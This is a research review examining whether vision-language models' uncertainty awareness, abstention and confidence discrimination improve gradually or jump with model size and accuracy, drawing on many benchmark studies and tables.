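The humility scores look much like an L. They average 60 for the five models between 70% and 73% accuracy, 58 for the four between 73% and 75%, and 60 for the five between 75% and 78%. The average rises to 67 for the seven models between 78% and 79%, and to 71 for the three most accurate.

The seven models that Tong and colleagues class as large-scale or proprietary are all above 78%, so the bend could reflect size or the developers' training methods rather than accuracy. Within that group, the most accurate model, Qwen3-VL-235B, has the lowest humility score.

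A bigger problem is that the score depends on how readily a model picks "None of the above", as well as on how well it recognises when that answer is correct. Molmo-D picks it about 20 times as often when it should as when it shouldn't, compared with about twice as often for Cambrian. Yet Cambrian scores 68 and Molmo-D 55, because Molmo-D hardly ever picks that option. Picking it so readily also lowers Cambrian's accuracy. On questions that had a right option, Cambrian was correct 76% of the time when it chose a specific one.

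The bell curves from the previous section offer a way to separate the two. Suppose each model has some internal sense of how likely it is that no option fits, and picks "None of the above" when this passes a cutoff. Suppose also that its readings follow a bell curve for questions with a right option and another, equally wide and further to the right, for questions without one. GPT-5 picked "None of the above" on 38.4% of the questions without a right option, which puts its cutoff 0.30 standard deviations above the middle of their curve. It did so on 3.1% of the others, which puts the same cutoff 1.86 standard deviations above the middle of theirs. The curves are therefore 1.57 apart, allowing for rounding, and the AUROC is Φ(1.57/√2), or 0.87. (AUROC here measures how well a model separates questions without a right option from questions with one, not right answers from wrong ones.)

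By this measure, the five groups of models above 70% accuracy average 0.77, 0.79, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.89, a fairly steady rise without the earlier bend. Qwen3-VL-235B, which looked like an exception, is level with the best. The humility score stayed flat up to 78% accuracy because the models in the middle of the range were especially unlikely to reject the options. Models between 73% and 78% accuracy wrongly picked "None of the above" about 2% of the time, compared with 6% for the group just below them and 3.5% for the models above.

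This calculation relies on two percentages per model and an assumption about the curves, so the individual figures are rough. But Tong and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model's readiness to pick "None of the above" matters. When they prompted 20 of the models to be cautious, the average humility score rose from 60 to 63, and they concluded that the models had become more inclined to pick "None of the above" but no better at detecting when no option fitted. When they replaced the photographs with noise, so that no specific option had any support, Gemma-3 picked "None of the above" on 79% of the questions, while InternVL3, which is 12 points more accurate on ordinary images, picked it on 38%.

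Five human annotators each answered 50 of the ordinary questions. They averaged 68% on those with a right specific option, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 77% on the same questions. But the annotators' humility score was higher, at 80 against Gemini's 75. The same calculation gives both an AUROC of 0.91, so the annotators' higher score may also come from being more ready to reject the specific options, though each annotator saw only eight questions without a right one. The annotators still separated questions with a right specific option from those without one much better than models of similar accuracy did, so this skill doesn't require an accuracy of 78%.

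### Different sizes of the same model

Comparing sizes within a family removes some of the differences in training that complicate the table above. Miyai and colleagues tested three sizes of InternVL2, an open family of vision-language models, among the 22 models in the 2025 version of their study. These are the results, including dual accuracy (success on both versions of a question), when the unsolvable version lacked the right option:

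| InternVL2 size | Accuracy on solvable questions | Dual accuracy, no hint | Dual accuracy, "None of the above" added | Dual accuracy, told to answer "None of the above" if no option is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 78.2% | 6.8% | 30.6% | 17.4% |
| 8B | 87.7% | 28.5% | 56.0% | 34.0% |
| 40B | 91.1% | 43.5% | 55.9% | 67.9% |

The last column is close to an L. Dual accuracy rises by 1.7 points for each point of accuracy between the two smaller models, and by 10 points for each point between the two larger ones. But when "None of the above" was an option instead, the curve rose and then went flat. With no hint, it steepened mildly. The models and images were the same each time, so the corner can't be a fixed property of the models.

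The shape of the curve also depends on what makes a question unsolvable. The three models scored 14.3%, 59.6% and 80.6% when they were given a similar instruction but an image unrelated to the question. These scores form a nearly straight line when plotted against the models' accuracy on the solvable versions.

In the LLaVA-OneVision family, by contrast, accuracy rose from 67% at 0.5 billion parameters to 86% at 7 billion, but dual accuracy without a hint fell from 22.2% to 4.5%. Miyai and colleagues gave several models the right answer in words and then asked them to choose from a list that didn't contain it. LLaVA-OneVision still did very poorly, so its main difficulty was probably rejecting a list of options rather than reading the image. Asking the 7B model to reason step by step raised its dual accuracy to 37.9%, a larger change than most of the differences between model sizes, while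 its accuracy on the solvable versions fell from 85.4% to 77.1%.

The LLaVA models that Chandu and colleagues tested do show a sudden rise, but between generations rather than between sizes. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, and "I don't know" counts as a correct answer to these. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The confidence-weighted score adds this probability when the answer is correct and subtracts it when the answer is wrong.

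| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence-weighted score | Score if fully confident in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 47.5 | 0.5 | −5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 47.9 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 54.1 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 62.8 | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 63.9 | 13.5 | 27.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 66.6 | 32.5 | 33.2 |

The scores are near zero at 47% to 48% accuracy and above 20 at 54%. The scoring rule would produce a change around there, since a model that is fully confident in every answer scores zero at 50% accuracy. (The last column ignores the half credit for partly right answers, which would raise its values slightly.) The rule alone would account for about 12 of the 18 points between LLaVA-1.5 13B and LLaVA-1.6 7B. LLaVA-1.6 7B scores higher despite being smaller, so size can't explain the rise. Going from 7B to 13B added only about 2 points to the score in each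 generation, although in LLaVA-1.6 it also added almost 9 points of accuracy.

The three LLaVA-1.6 models have a second bend on the questions that Chandu and colleagues call epistemic, such as those about an object erased from the picture. At accuracies of 53%, 67% and 71%, the scores are 26.6, 28.1 and 40.0. On questions that are inherently unpredictable or ambiguous, the same models score 11.4, 14.3 and 21.3 at accuracies of 55.5%, 56.7% and 60.0%, which is close to a straight line. If the 34B model had passed a general threshold of awareness, we would expect a bend in both sets of scores.

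Training can also improve results more than model size does. Chandu and colleagues tuned a 7B LLaVA-1.5 model on their own examples, and it reached 78% accuracy and a confidence-weighted score of 42.5, compared with 49% and 1.3 when tuned on the usual data. That score is 10 points higher than that of the 34B model without this tuning. However, the training questions closely resembled the test questions.

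Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *KnowHal*, tested a related skill, rejecting false premises. They collected 1,800 images and wrote eight questions for each. Four are ordinary questions about what the image shows or about related facts. The other four contain a mistake the model has to notice, such as an object that isn't there or an action that nobody in the picture is performing.

| InternVL3.5 size | Ordinary questions right | False premises rejected |
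|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested | 42.2% | 7.2% |
| 4B | not stated | 34.6% |
| 8B | 54.1% | 33.3% |
| 14B | 53.5% | 31.2% |
| Largest tested | 59.7% | 38.2% |

There is a jump here, but it comes at the bottom of the range. The 4B model rejects almost five times as many false premises as the smallest one, and the larger models add little. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues describe the improvement with size as consistent, but the 14B model does slightly worse than the 8B model on both kinds of question. (It is an "Instruct" version, so a difference in training may be responsible.)

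In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 51.7% in the smallest model to 76.9% in the largest, while the share of false premises the models rejected rose only from 47.9% to 56.3%.

### Models with similar accuracy

In Miyai and colleagues' results, models with nearly the same accuracy often have different awareness scores, whereas the scores should be similar if a critical accuracy level governed awareness. Five models got between 83% and 85% of the solvable questions right in the test with missing options. Their dual accuracies without a hint were 0.0% for CogVLM2, 0.7% for xGen-MM, 11.5% for Qwen2-VL 7B, 45.6% for GPT-4o and 50.5% for LLaVA-NeXT 34B. Over all 22 models, the correlation between accuracy on the original questions and how well models declined unsolvable ones ranged from 0.07 to 0.39, depending on the prompt and the type of flaw. Miyai and colleagues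 suggest that commercial developers train their models to refuse, whereas developers of open models mostly compete on benchmarks that don't reward refusal.

With differences this large, the choice of models can create a slope. In Li and colleagues' main results, the six models below 70% accuracy on ordinary questions reject 28% of false premises on average, and the eight above 73% reject 45%. Three of those eight are Qwen models, which reject 56% to 58%, and without them the group's average is 38%. GLM-4.6V matches the most accurate Qwen model on ordinary questions (77%) but rejects only 31% of false premises.

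The same three models can also give differently shaped curves on two sets of questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues took university-level exam questions with images from MMMU and questions about long documents from MMLongBench-Doc. They made about half of them unanswerable by masking parts of images, hiding pages, altering figures, adding contradictory captions or asking about periods that a document didn't cover. The table shows the models' accuracy with an ordinary prompt. It also shows the difference between their abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions in runs where models were warned about wrong answers.

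| Model | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: difference in abstention | Documents: accuracy | Documents: difference in abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50% | 16 points | 58% | 31 points |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 26 points | 63% | 47 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 37 points | 67% | 62 points |

On documents, the difference rises with accuracy in almost a straight line. On exam questions, GPT-5 is the most accurate but comes second for appropriate abstention. Madhusudhan and colleagues' own summary measure ranks the models in the same order on both sets of questions. It is a correlation coefficient that equals 1 if a model answers every answerable question correctly and declines all the others. From the least to the most accurate model, the best coefficients under any prompt are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.43 on documents, and 0.11, 0.26 and 0.20 on exam questions.

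With only three models, neither set of results could establish a threshold, but both show that how often a model declines to answer depends heavily on what is wrong with the question. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 86% of the document questions whose evidence had been removed and 38% of those with a contradictory caption. It declined 79% of the exam questions reworded to ask for something unavailable, but only 26% of those where part of the image was missing. The same model would therefore score much higher on a benchmark with more of the obvious flaws.

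Pramono and colleagues tested more models on their physics videos, and their results look like a jump only with the prompt that told models when to say "I don't know". With the ordinary prompt, three of their 16 models were between 35% and 54% accurate, and the other 13 were between 63% and 72%. The three less accurate models abstained more often on unanswerable items than on answerable ones by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 24 points for the other 13. With the "I don't know" prompt, the average difference was 38 points for the less accurate models and 62 points for the others.

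No models have accuracies between 54% and 63%, the range where the second pair of averages alone might suggest a threshold. The three less accurate models are also all small and open, while most of the others are large commercial systems. GPT-5 Mini fits poorly with a threshold in that range because it was 66% accurate, but its difference was only 33 points even with the more explicit prompt.

Studies that measure uncertainty by the number of options a model can't rule out disagree about whether it is related to accuracy. Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 20 vision-language models on five sets of questions and found that the two weren't related. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* used a similar method on 18 models and six sets of questions and found that the more certain models were also more accurate.

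### Models from 2026

Results from the newest models in these benchmarks don't strengthen the case for a jump. Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Grok 4.3 are almost exactly as accurate as the older GPT-5 on Tong and colleagues' questions. Their implied AUROCs are within 0.02 of GPT-5's, as we would expect if awareness rose steadily with accuracy.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, breaks the pattern on Li and colleagues' benchmark. It answered more ordinary questions correctly than GPT-5.2 (73.6% against 67.9%) but rejected fewer false premises (30.6% against 40.4%). The rejection rate was lower in all four question categories (objects, attributes, relations and background knowledge). An automatic judge scored most of these replies, but its scores matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of another model's replies, so judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop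 of about ten points.

Small models can also do well when the task is easy enough. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on foggy and underwater images with decreasing visibility. The models could choose an option that said the image was too unclear to decide. Four of them chose it more often as their accuracy fell, and on 85% to 97% of the questions in fog with a visibility of 7.8 metres. One of the four, Qwen 2B, abstained on only 53% of those questions when the option was "I don't know" instead. The fifth model chose the original option on 96% of perfectly clear images, so its abstentions were uninformative.

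These results are evidence against a jump that occurs only in large models, at least for plainly unreadable images. They don't show whether larger models are better at noticing subtler problems, such as gaps in their own knowledge.

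## Do larger models' confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones better?

Larger multimodal models separate their right answers from their wrong ones somewhat better, but only with certain confidence signals. None of the main studies shows a jump at a critical accuracy. Discrimination (AUROC) is the most direct evidence here because, unlike the composite scores in the previous two sections, it doesn't change with the penalty or with how readily a model declines to answer.

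### Twelve models, three signals

Seifi and colleagues tested three sizes from each of two generations of InternVL and Qwen-VL, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used six sets of questions, with answers ranging from an option number to several sentences. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference and marked it right or wrong.

The main results average three confidence signals. One is token entropy, taken as the highest entropy at any step of a reply. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The signal comes from a second reply generated with more randomness, because at the usual low randomness setting nearly all the probability goes to one token.

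The second signal, self-evaluation, is the hybrid method from the first section, in which the model judges whether its own answer is true.

The third, kernel language entropy, samples ten replies and measures how far their meanings diverge. A text model checks whether each reply implies each of the others, and the method converts the resulting network of links into a single number.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, average of three signals | AUROC, self-evaluation | Coverage at 20% risk |
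|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 2B | 49.5% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| InternVL2 8B | 57.3% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| InternVL2 26B | 62.9% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 57.8% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 67.4% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 70.7% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 48.0% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61.2% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 67.7% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
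| Qwen3-VL 2B | 54.4% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.8% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.1% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Across the twelve models, accuracy ranges from 48.0% to 70.7% and coverage from 0.20 to 0.61, but average AUROC ranges only from 0.67 to 0.75. Accuracy correlates at 0.94 with coverage and 0.59 with AUROC. The rise in AUROC also comes early, whereas an L-shaped curve would be flat first and steep later. The three models below 55% accuracy average 0.68, the four between 57% and 63% average 0.72, and the five above 65% average 0.71.

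Besides the 8B InternVL pair described in the first section, three pairs of models from successive generations rose in accuracy while staying similar in size. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points for the 2B InternVL models, 6.4 for the 2B Qwen models and 4.6 for the 7B and 8B Qwen models. Their average AUROC changed by +0.02, +0.01 and −0.02, respectively.

On individual benchmarks, discrimination can fall as accuracy rises. The three Qwen3-VL models got 30%, 54% and 62% of the university-level MMMU questions right, while the AUROC of their token entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.71 to 0.70. The averages in the table don't show such cases. They also give a set of 60 questions the same weight as one of 2,017, so they are less precise than two decimal places suggest. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark that separates uncertainty about the image from uncertainty about the text, also found that how well uncertainty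 methods work depends heavily on the model.

### Why coverage rises so much faster

A risk of at most 20% means at least four right answers for every wrong one. A model that is 48.0% accurate starts with 0.9 right answers for every wrong one, so its confidence signal has to improve the ratio more than fourfold. A model that is 70.7% accurate starts with 2.4, so the ratio has to improve by only two thirds. A model above 80% accuracy can answer every question and stay within the risk limit, even if its confidence signal doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

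In the bell-curve model used earlier, holding AUROC at 0.71 gives coverage of 0.09 at 48.0% accuracy, 0.30 at 60% and 0.66 at 70.7%. Differences in accuracy alone could therefore produce a wider range of coverage than Seifi and colleagues observed. Coverage also rises faster between 60% and 70.7% accuracy than between 48.0% and 60%, so, like the penalty score, it curves upward even though discrimination stays the same.

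The observed range is probably narrower because each model's figure averages easy and hard benchmarks. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the models averaged 85% accuracy, and token entropy at the low-randomness setting had an AUROC of 0.59 but an average coverage of 0.90. On MMMU, where accuracy averaged 46%, token entropy at the higher-randomness setting had an AUROC of 0.72 but a coverage of 0.15.

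Small differences in AUROC can still change coverage substantially. In the bell-curve model, raising AUROC from 0.67 to 0.75 at 61% accuracy increases coverage from 0.19 to 0.44. Accuracy matters too. Qwen2-VL 72B had the highest average AUROC (0.75), but InternVL3.5 38B, at 0.71, had slightly higher coverage because it was more accurate.

### The signal that improves with size

Self-evaluation's AUROC rises with model size, while that of the other signals stays nearly flat. Self-evaluation averages 0.66 for the 2B models, 0.71 for the 7B and 8B models and 0.75 for the largest four. Token entropy stays at 0.67 to 0.68, and kernel language entropy at 0.73 to 0.75. At the largest sizes, asking a model about its own answer is therefore about as informative as using kernel language entropy to compare ten more replies, and takes much less compute.

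Self-evaluation appears to improve faster at higher accuracy because accuracy gains shrink as models grow, while self-evaluation keeps improving at roughly the same pace. The three size groups average 52%, 63% and 68% accuracy, and AUROC rises by 0.05 over the first 10.5 points of accuracy and by 0.04 over the next 4.7. The first step is roughly a fourfold increase in size and the second a fivefold one, so the improvement per doubling of size slows slightly.

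The families don't share a critical accuracy either. In InternVL2, most of the gain comes between the two smaller models. In the other three families, self-evaluation improves faster, relative to accuracy, between the two larger ones. With three sizes per family, any change in the rate of improvement has to appear at the middle model, whatever its accuracy. Self-evaluation can also differ between models with about the same accuracy. InternVL3.5 8B and Qwen2-VL 72B are both between 67% and 68% accurate, but their AUROCs for self-evaluation are 0.71 and 0.77.

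Answer length can matter as much as the choice of model. Seifi and colleagues asked every model the same 218 questions twice, once requesting a brief answer and once a detailed one. Accuracy hardly changed (55.4% and 54.6%), but with detailed answers the AUROC of self-evaluation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, while token entropy's fell from 0.74 to 0.57. A one-word answer gives a model little to evaluate, and in a long answer, the entropy of a single token is a poor guide to whether the whole answer is right. A comparison of model sizes could therefore mislead if the larger models also wrote longer answers.

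Stated confidence did not become reliable as models grew. In InternVL2, the share of usable confidence statements that gave the maximum value rose from 73% in the smallest model to 89% in the largest. In Qwen3-VL, that share fell from 91% to 74%, but the largest model gave no usable number in 16% of its replies.

### A large gain between two sizes

The largest improvement with size appears in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up to the food-photograph study described in the first section. The models chose among four dishes for each of 100 photographs, shown clean and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels of severity. Two of the models were 4-bit versions, which store each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory.

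| Qwen2-VL model | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

From the smaller to the larger 4-bit model, the AUROC of token probabilities rises by 0.18 and that of stated confidence by 0.08. The larger model always gave a confidence number when asked, while the smaller one did so only 64% of the time. But the larger model's numbers barely separated right answers from wrong ones in 8 of the 19 conditions, where their AUROC was 0.60 or less. Ferdous concludes that scale widens the gap between what a model's probabilities reveal and what it states.

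The 16-bit model has the same 2 billion parameters as the first model in the table, but its token probabilities already reach an AUROC of 0.95. Most of the apparent effect of size could therefore be damage from compression that the 7B model avoided or made up for. The study can't separate the effects of size and compression without a 16-bit 7B model. AUROC rises by 0.15 between the two versions of the 2B model, whose accuracies differ by only 1.6 points, and then levels off. Plotting the three models against accuracy would therefore suggest a threshold near 90%, even though the models on either side of the jump are the same size.

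Seifi and colleagues tested the same two sizes of Qwen2-VL, without 4-bit compression, on harder and more varied questions. Going from 2B to 7B raised accuracy by 13 points, but raised AUROC by only 0.04 or 0.05 for each of the three signals.

The 7B model also made few errors on the food photographs from which to estimate AUROC. At 93.5% accuracy, it averaged about six or seven errors per condition. It made about 20 in severe low light, where its AUROC was 0.89, with a margin of error reaching down to 0.80. Ferdous's two studies also report different accuracies for the 16-bit 2B model in severe low light, 22% in one and 60% in the other, so the results may be sensitive to details of the procedure.

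A small size also doesn't guarantee a weak or strong signal. In the earlier study, Ferdous also tested SmolVLM, another model of about 2 billion parameters. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on clean images, compared with 0.92 for Qwen2-VL 2B. With so few wrong answers, though, the margin of error for SmolVLM ran from 0.58 to 1.00.

Even with precise figures, two model sizes could not show a threshold. Any two points fit a straight line, but they also fit a curve that stays flat until 6 billion parameters and then jumps, or one that jumps at 3 billion and then stays flat. Detecting a bend requires at least one more size, and Ferdous acknowledges that two sizes only indicate a direction.

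### How prediction sets measure uncertainty

Two other studies compare more models, but they measure uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, which the second section introduced. To include the right option 90% of the time, the method in its basic form works as follows:

1. Give the model some calibration questions with known answers. For each question, record a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model gave that option little probability.
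2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 questions, this is the 18th. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new question, keep every option whose own score is 0.85 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.
4. Count the options in the set. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05, the set contains the first two, so its size is 2.

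If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, at least 90% of the sets should contain the right answer. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets have to be larger.

An alternative, the adaptive rule, scores each option by adding its probability to those of all more probable options. In the example, the four scores would be 0.62, 0.83, 0.95 and 1. The rest of the procedure is the same.

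Sets may shrink as models grow only because accuracy rises, without any improvement in discrimination. Suppose Model D's first choice is right on 75% of questions and its second choice on another 17%, and it always gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.17. Reaching 90% takes both options, so every set has two. Model E's first choice is right on 92% of questions, and it always gives that choice a probability of 0.92, so every set has one. Model E's sets are half the size of Model D's, but each model is equally confident in all its answers, so both have an AUROC of 0.5.

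### Is there a bend in the set sizes?

*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* concludes that larger models consistently have better uncertainty estimates. It tested 18 models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using the basic rule, the adaptive rule and a third rule based on the margin between the two most probable options. Sixteen models supplied token probabilities, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had to state a likelihood for each option. Claude's results are identical on all six sets, which is hardly plausible, so it is safer to leave these two models out.

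Among the other 16, set size falls almost in a straight line as accuracy rises. If we split them into four groups by accuracy, the groups' mean accuracies are 35%, 42%, 50% and 56%, and their mean set sizes are 4.83, 4.48, 4.22 and 3.95. The correlation between accuracy and set size is −0.94.

InternVL3's accuracy is 40.0% at 1B, 51.1% at 2B and 56.8% at 8B, and its published mean set sizes are 4.6, 4.1 and 3.7. These figures imply that the sets shrink by 0.045 options per point of accuracy from 1B to 2B and by 0.070 from 2B to 8B, but rounding alone could produce this difference. If the true sizes were 4.65, 4.05 and 3.75, all within rounding error, the two rates would be almost equal.

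Averaging each model's 18 results (six question sets under three rules) gives more precise figures. The table also includes Gemma 3, the other family with three sizes.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean set size | Basic rule | Margin rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 1B | 40.0% | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.62 | 4.85 |
| InternVL3 2B | 51.1% | 4.05 | 3.60 | 4.17 | 4.38 |
| InternVL3 8B | 56.8% | 3.74 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 4.25 |
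| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 4.68 | 4.43 | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.9% | 4.38 | 4.05 | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 4.07 | 3.73 | 4.17 | 4.30 |

For InternVL3, the rates are now 0.047 and 0.054, so hardly any bend is left. Its direction depends on the rule, since the decline speeds up with the basic and margin rules and slows down with the adaptive one. It also depends on MMMU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and the sets are far larger than on the other benchmarks. Without MMMU-Pro, the decline slows slightly between the second and third models.

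Gemma 3 has a clearer bend near 50% accuracy, where the decline speeds up from 0.038 to 0.072 options per point. But its decline speeds up with the adaptive rule and slows down with the margin rule, the reverse of InternVL3. The decline speeds up in both families only with the basic rule, by about a quarter in InternVL3 and a half in Gemma 3. If something changed in these models at about 50% accuracy, the results should be more consistent across the three rules.

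The study also reports the entropy of the models' probabilities over the options, which falls faster among the largest InternVL3 models (1.18, 0.93 and 0.61). But low entropy only means that a model concentrates its probability on few options, whether or not they are right. The Gemma 3 models have some of the lowest entropies in the study, between 0.07 and 0.21, but not the smallest sets.

Several results contradict the claim of consistent improvement with size. Qwen2.5-VL is 12 points more accurate on MMMU at 72B than at 3B, but its sets are slightly larger (3.5 against 3.3). The adaptive rule accounts for the whole difference in set size. The 72B model's sets are also slightly larger on AI2D, a collection of questions about science diagrams. Over all six benchmarks, a 24-fold increase in parameters reduced Qwen2.5-VL's mean set size only from 4.3 to 4.1. Gemma 3 12B is more accurate than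 the 4B model on visual mathematics problems, but its sets are larger.

### An earlier study that found no alignment

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to 20 older models and concluded that accuracy and uncertainty were not aligned. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The main comparison covers ten models whose language components have 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Monkey-Chat was the second most accurate (71.3%) but had the second-largest sets (2.93). MoE-LLaVA-Phi2, with a 2.7B language component, was eighth in accuracy (67.0%) but had the fourth-smallest sets (2.55).

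The disagreement with the later study is smaller than it seems. The ten models' accuracies span only 10 points, versus 24 for the 16 models above, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. The correlation between accuracy and set size is still −0.54, but it weakens to −0.20 without Qwen-VL-Chat, which has the lowest accuracy and the largest sets. Qwen-VL-Chat also has the lowest calibration error of the ten, another case in which good calibration is a poor guide to how well a model narrows down the options.

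The adaptive rule probably adds noise to both studies. In Kostumov and colleagues' results, its sets contained the right answer 94% to 98% of the time, above the 90% target, so they were larger than necessary by an amount that varied between models. The basic rule's sets contained the right answer 89% to 90% of the time.

The effect of size varied by family. In MobileVLM V2, accuracy rose from 1.7B to 3B to 7B, but the average set size hardly changed, and each of the three models had the largest sets on at least one benchmark. The LLaVA-v1.6 results look more like a threshold, with similar set sizes at 7B and 13B (2.41 and 2.36) and much smaller ones at 34B. Kostumov and colleagues suggest that uncertainty falls only when the language component becomes far larger. But accuracy followed the same pattern, rising by 2 points from 7B to 13B and by much more at 34B, and we would expect smaller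 sets from that accuracy gain alone.

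## Do larger models decline to answer more often when they should?

Sometimes they do, but the gains are gradual and uneven, and a new prompt can change abstention far more than a larger model does.

### Four sizes of Qwen3-VL

In embodied question answering, a system answers questions about a space it moves through, such as a flat. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, collected 500 questions about videos of indoor spaces from 50 people and found that 32% couldn't be answered reliably from the video. They then built a benchmark that pairs 1,636 questions a model should decline to answer with 1,636 answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions are about what is inside a closed box or who put a vase on a table. Others are about an object that isn't there, refer to "the white cabinet" in a room with several, or depend on personal taste. In most of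 the tests, the models saw images from a recorded tour and didn't choose where to look.

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, and precision is the share of the questions it declines that are unanswerable. Half of the questions are answerable, so the share of answerable questions that the model declines is recall × (1 − precision)/precision. The last column of the table is calculated from recall and this share, using the bell-curve method from the third section. The answer score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a model's answers match the reference answers.

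| Qwen3-VL version | Answer score | Recall | Precision | Needless abstentions | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 61.3 | 23.6% | 66.6% | 11.9% | 0.63 |
| 4B | 71.4 | 27.9% | 80.7% | 6.7% | 0.74 |
| 8B | 72.6 | 33.9% | 82.0% | 7.5% | 0.77 |
| 32B | 76.0 | 31.3% | 87.5% | 4.5% | 0.80 |
| 2B Thinking | 67.0 | 25.6% | 74.8% | 8.6% | 0.69 |
| 4B Thinking | 72.7 | 27.1% | 81.7% | 6.1% | 0.75 |
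| 8B Thinking | 73.9 | 27.0% | 83.7% | 5.3% | 0.76 |
| 32B Thinking | 76.0 | 21.7% | 91.7% | 2.0% | 0.82 |

Recall doesn't jump abruptly between model sizes. In the ordinary versions, it rises by 4 points, then by 6, then falls by almost 3. In the "Thinking" versions, it hardly changes up to 8B, then falls by 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that scaling improves abstention within both Qwen3-VL and the older Qwen2.5-VL, whose 7B model had a recall of 28.6%, but the largest Qwen3-VL models don't fit that conclusion. Small differences may be noise, since two models appear in two separate comparisons, and their recall differs between the comparisons by 0.6 and 1.3 points.

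Recall is lower at 32B, but the models of that size also decline fewer answerable questions. They seem less likely to abstain in general, so the lower recall doesn't mean that they are less aware. The implied AUROC rises with every step up in size in both versions. Its largest gain per doubling of size comes between 2B and 4B, at the bottom of the range, where the hypothesis predicts a flat curve.

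### Other families and robot instructions

Across model families, larger models do not reliably abstain more often. Of the models Wu and colleagues compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall, at 42.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 32.1%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 4B (27.3%) both scored higher than GPT-5 (22.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%). People declined 91.2% of the same questions. GPT-4o, which judged the replies, missed about 15% of the abstentions that human judges recognised, so the models' true figures are probably somewhat higher.

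The totals also depend on the mix of questions. Gemini declined 86% of the questions whose answer was missing from the images, but only 4% of those that could refer to several objects. No model declined more than 11% of these ambiguous questions, while people declined 89%.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested models as robot planners. Its benchmark pairs 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as "Move that over there" with no indication of what to move or where. GPT-5.4 Nano declined 12.5% of the instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini 14.2% and the full GPT-5.4 12.9%.

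Although the totals are similar, the models differ on particular kinds of instruction. The full model declined 29% of contradictory instructions, compared with 17% for Mini. But when an instruction required a sense that the robot lacked, such as smell, Mini declined 26% and the full model 9%. The rate came closest to a jump on instructions that depend on the user's taste, rising from 4% for Nano to 16% for Mini and 17% for the full model.

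Models should abstain on every instruction in the benchmark, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the full GPT-5.4 is more selective about when it abstains than the smaller versions are. Greater selectivity was the main improvement in the larger Qwen3-VL models.

### Large changes at a fixed size

Wu and colleagues added a short instruction telling Qwen2.5-VL 7B that a question might require abstention and that the model should first decide whether to respond. Recall rose from 28.6% to 75.9%. Among the ordinary Qwen3-VL models, the highest recall was only 10 percentage points above the lowest.

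The prompt made the model abstain more often but didn't make it better at choosing when to abstain. Precision fell from 76.9% to 56.8% as needless abstentions rose from 9% to 58% of answerable questions. The share of questions on which the model correctly chose between answering and abstaining stayed almost the same (60.0% and 59.1%), and the implied AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

A longer prompt describing the five kinds of unanswerable question produced a recall of 61.9% and a needless abstention rate of 41%. With the same prompt, a system that explored simulated buildings on its own reached a recall of 99.5% but a precision of 49.9%, about what it would get by declining every question.

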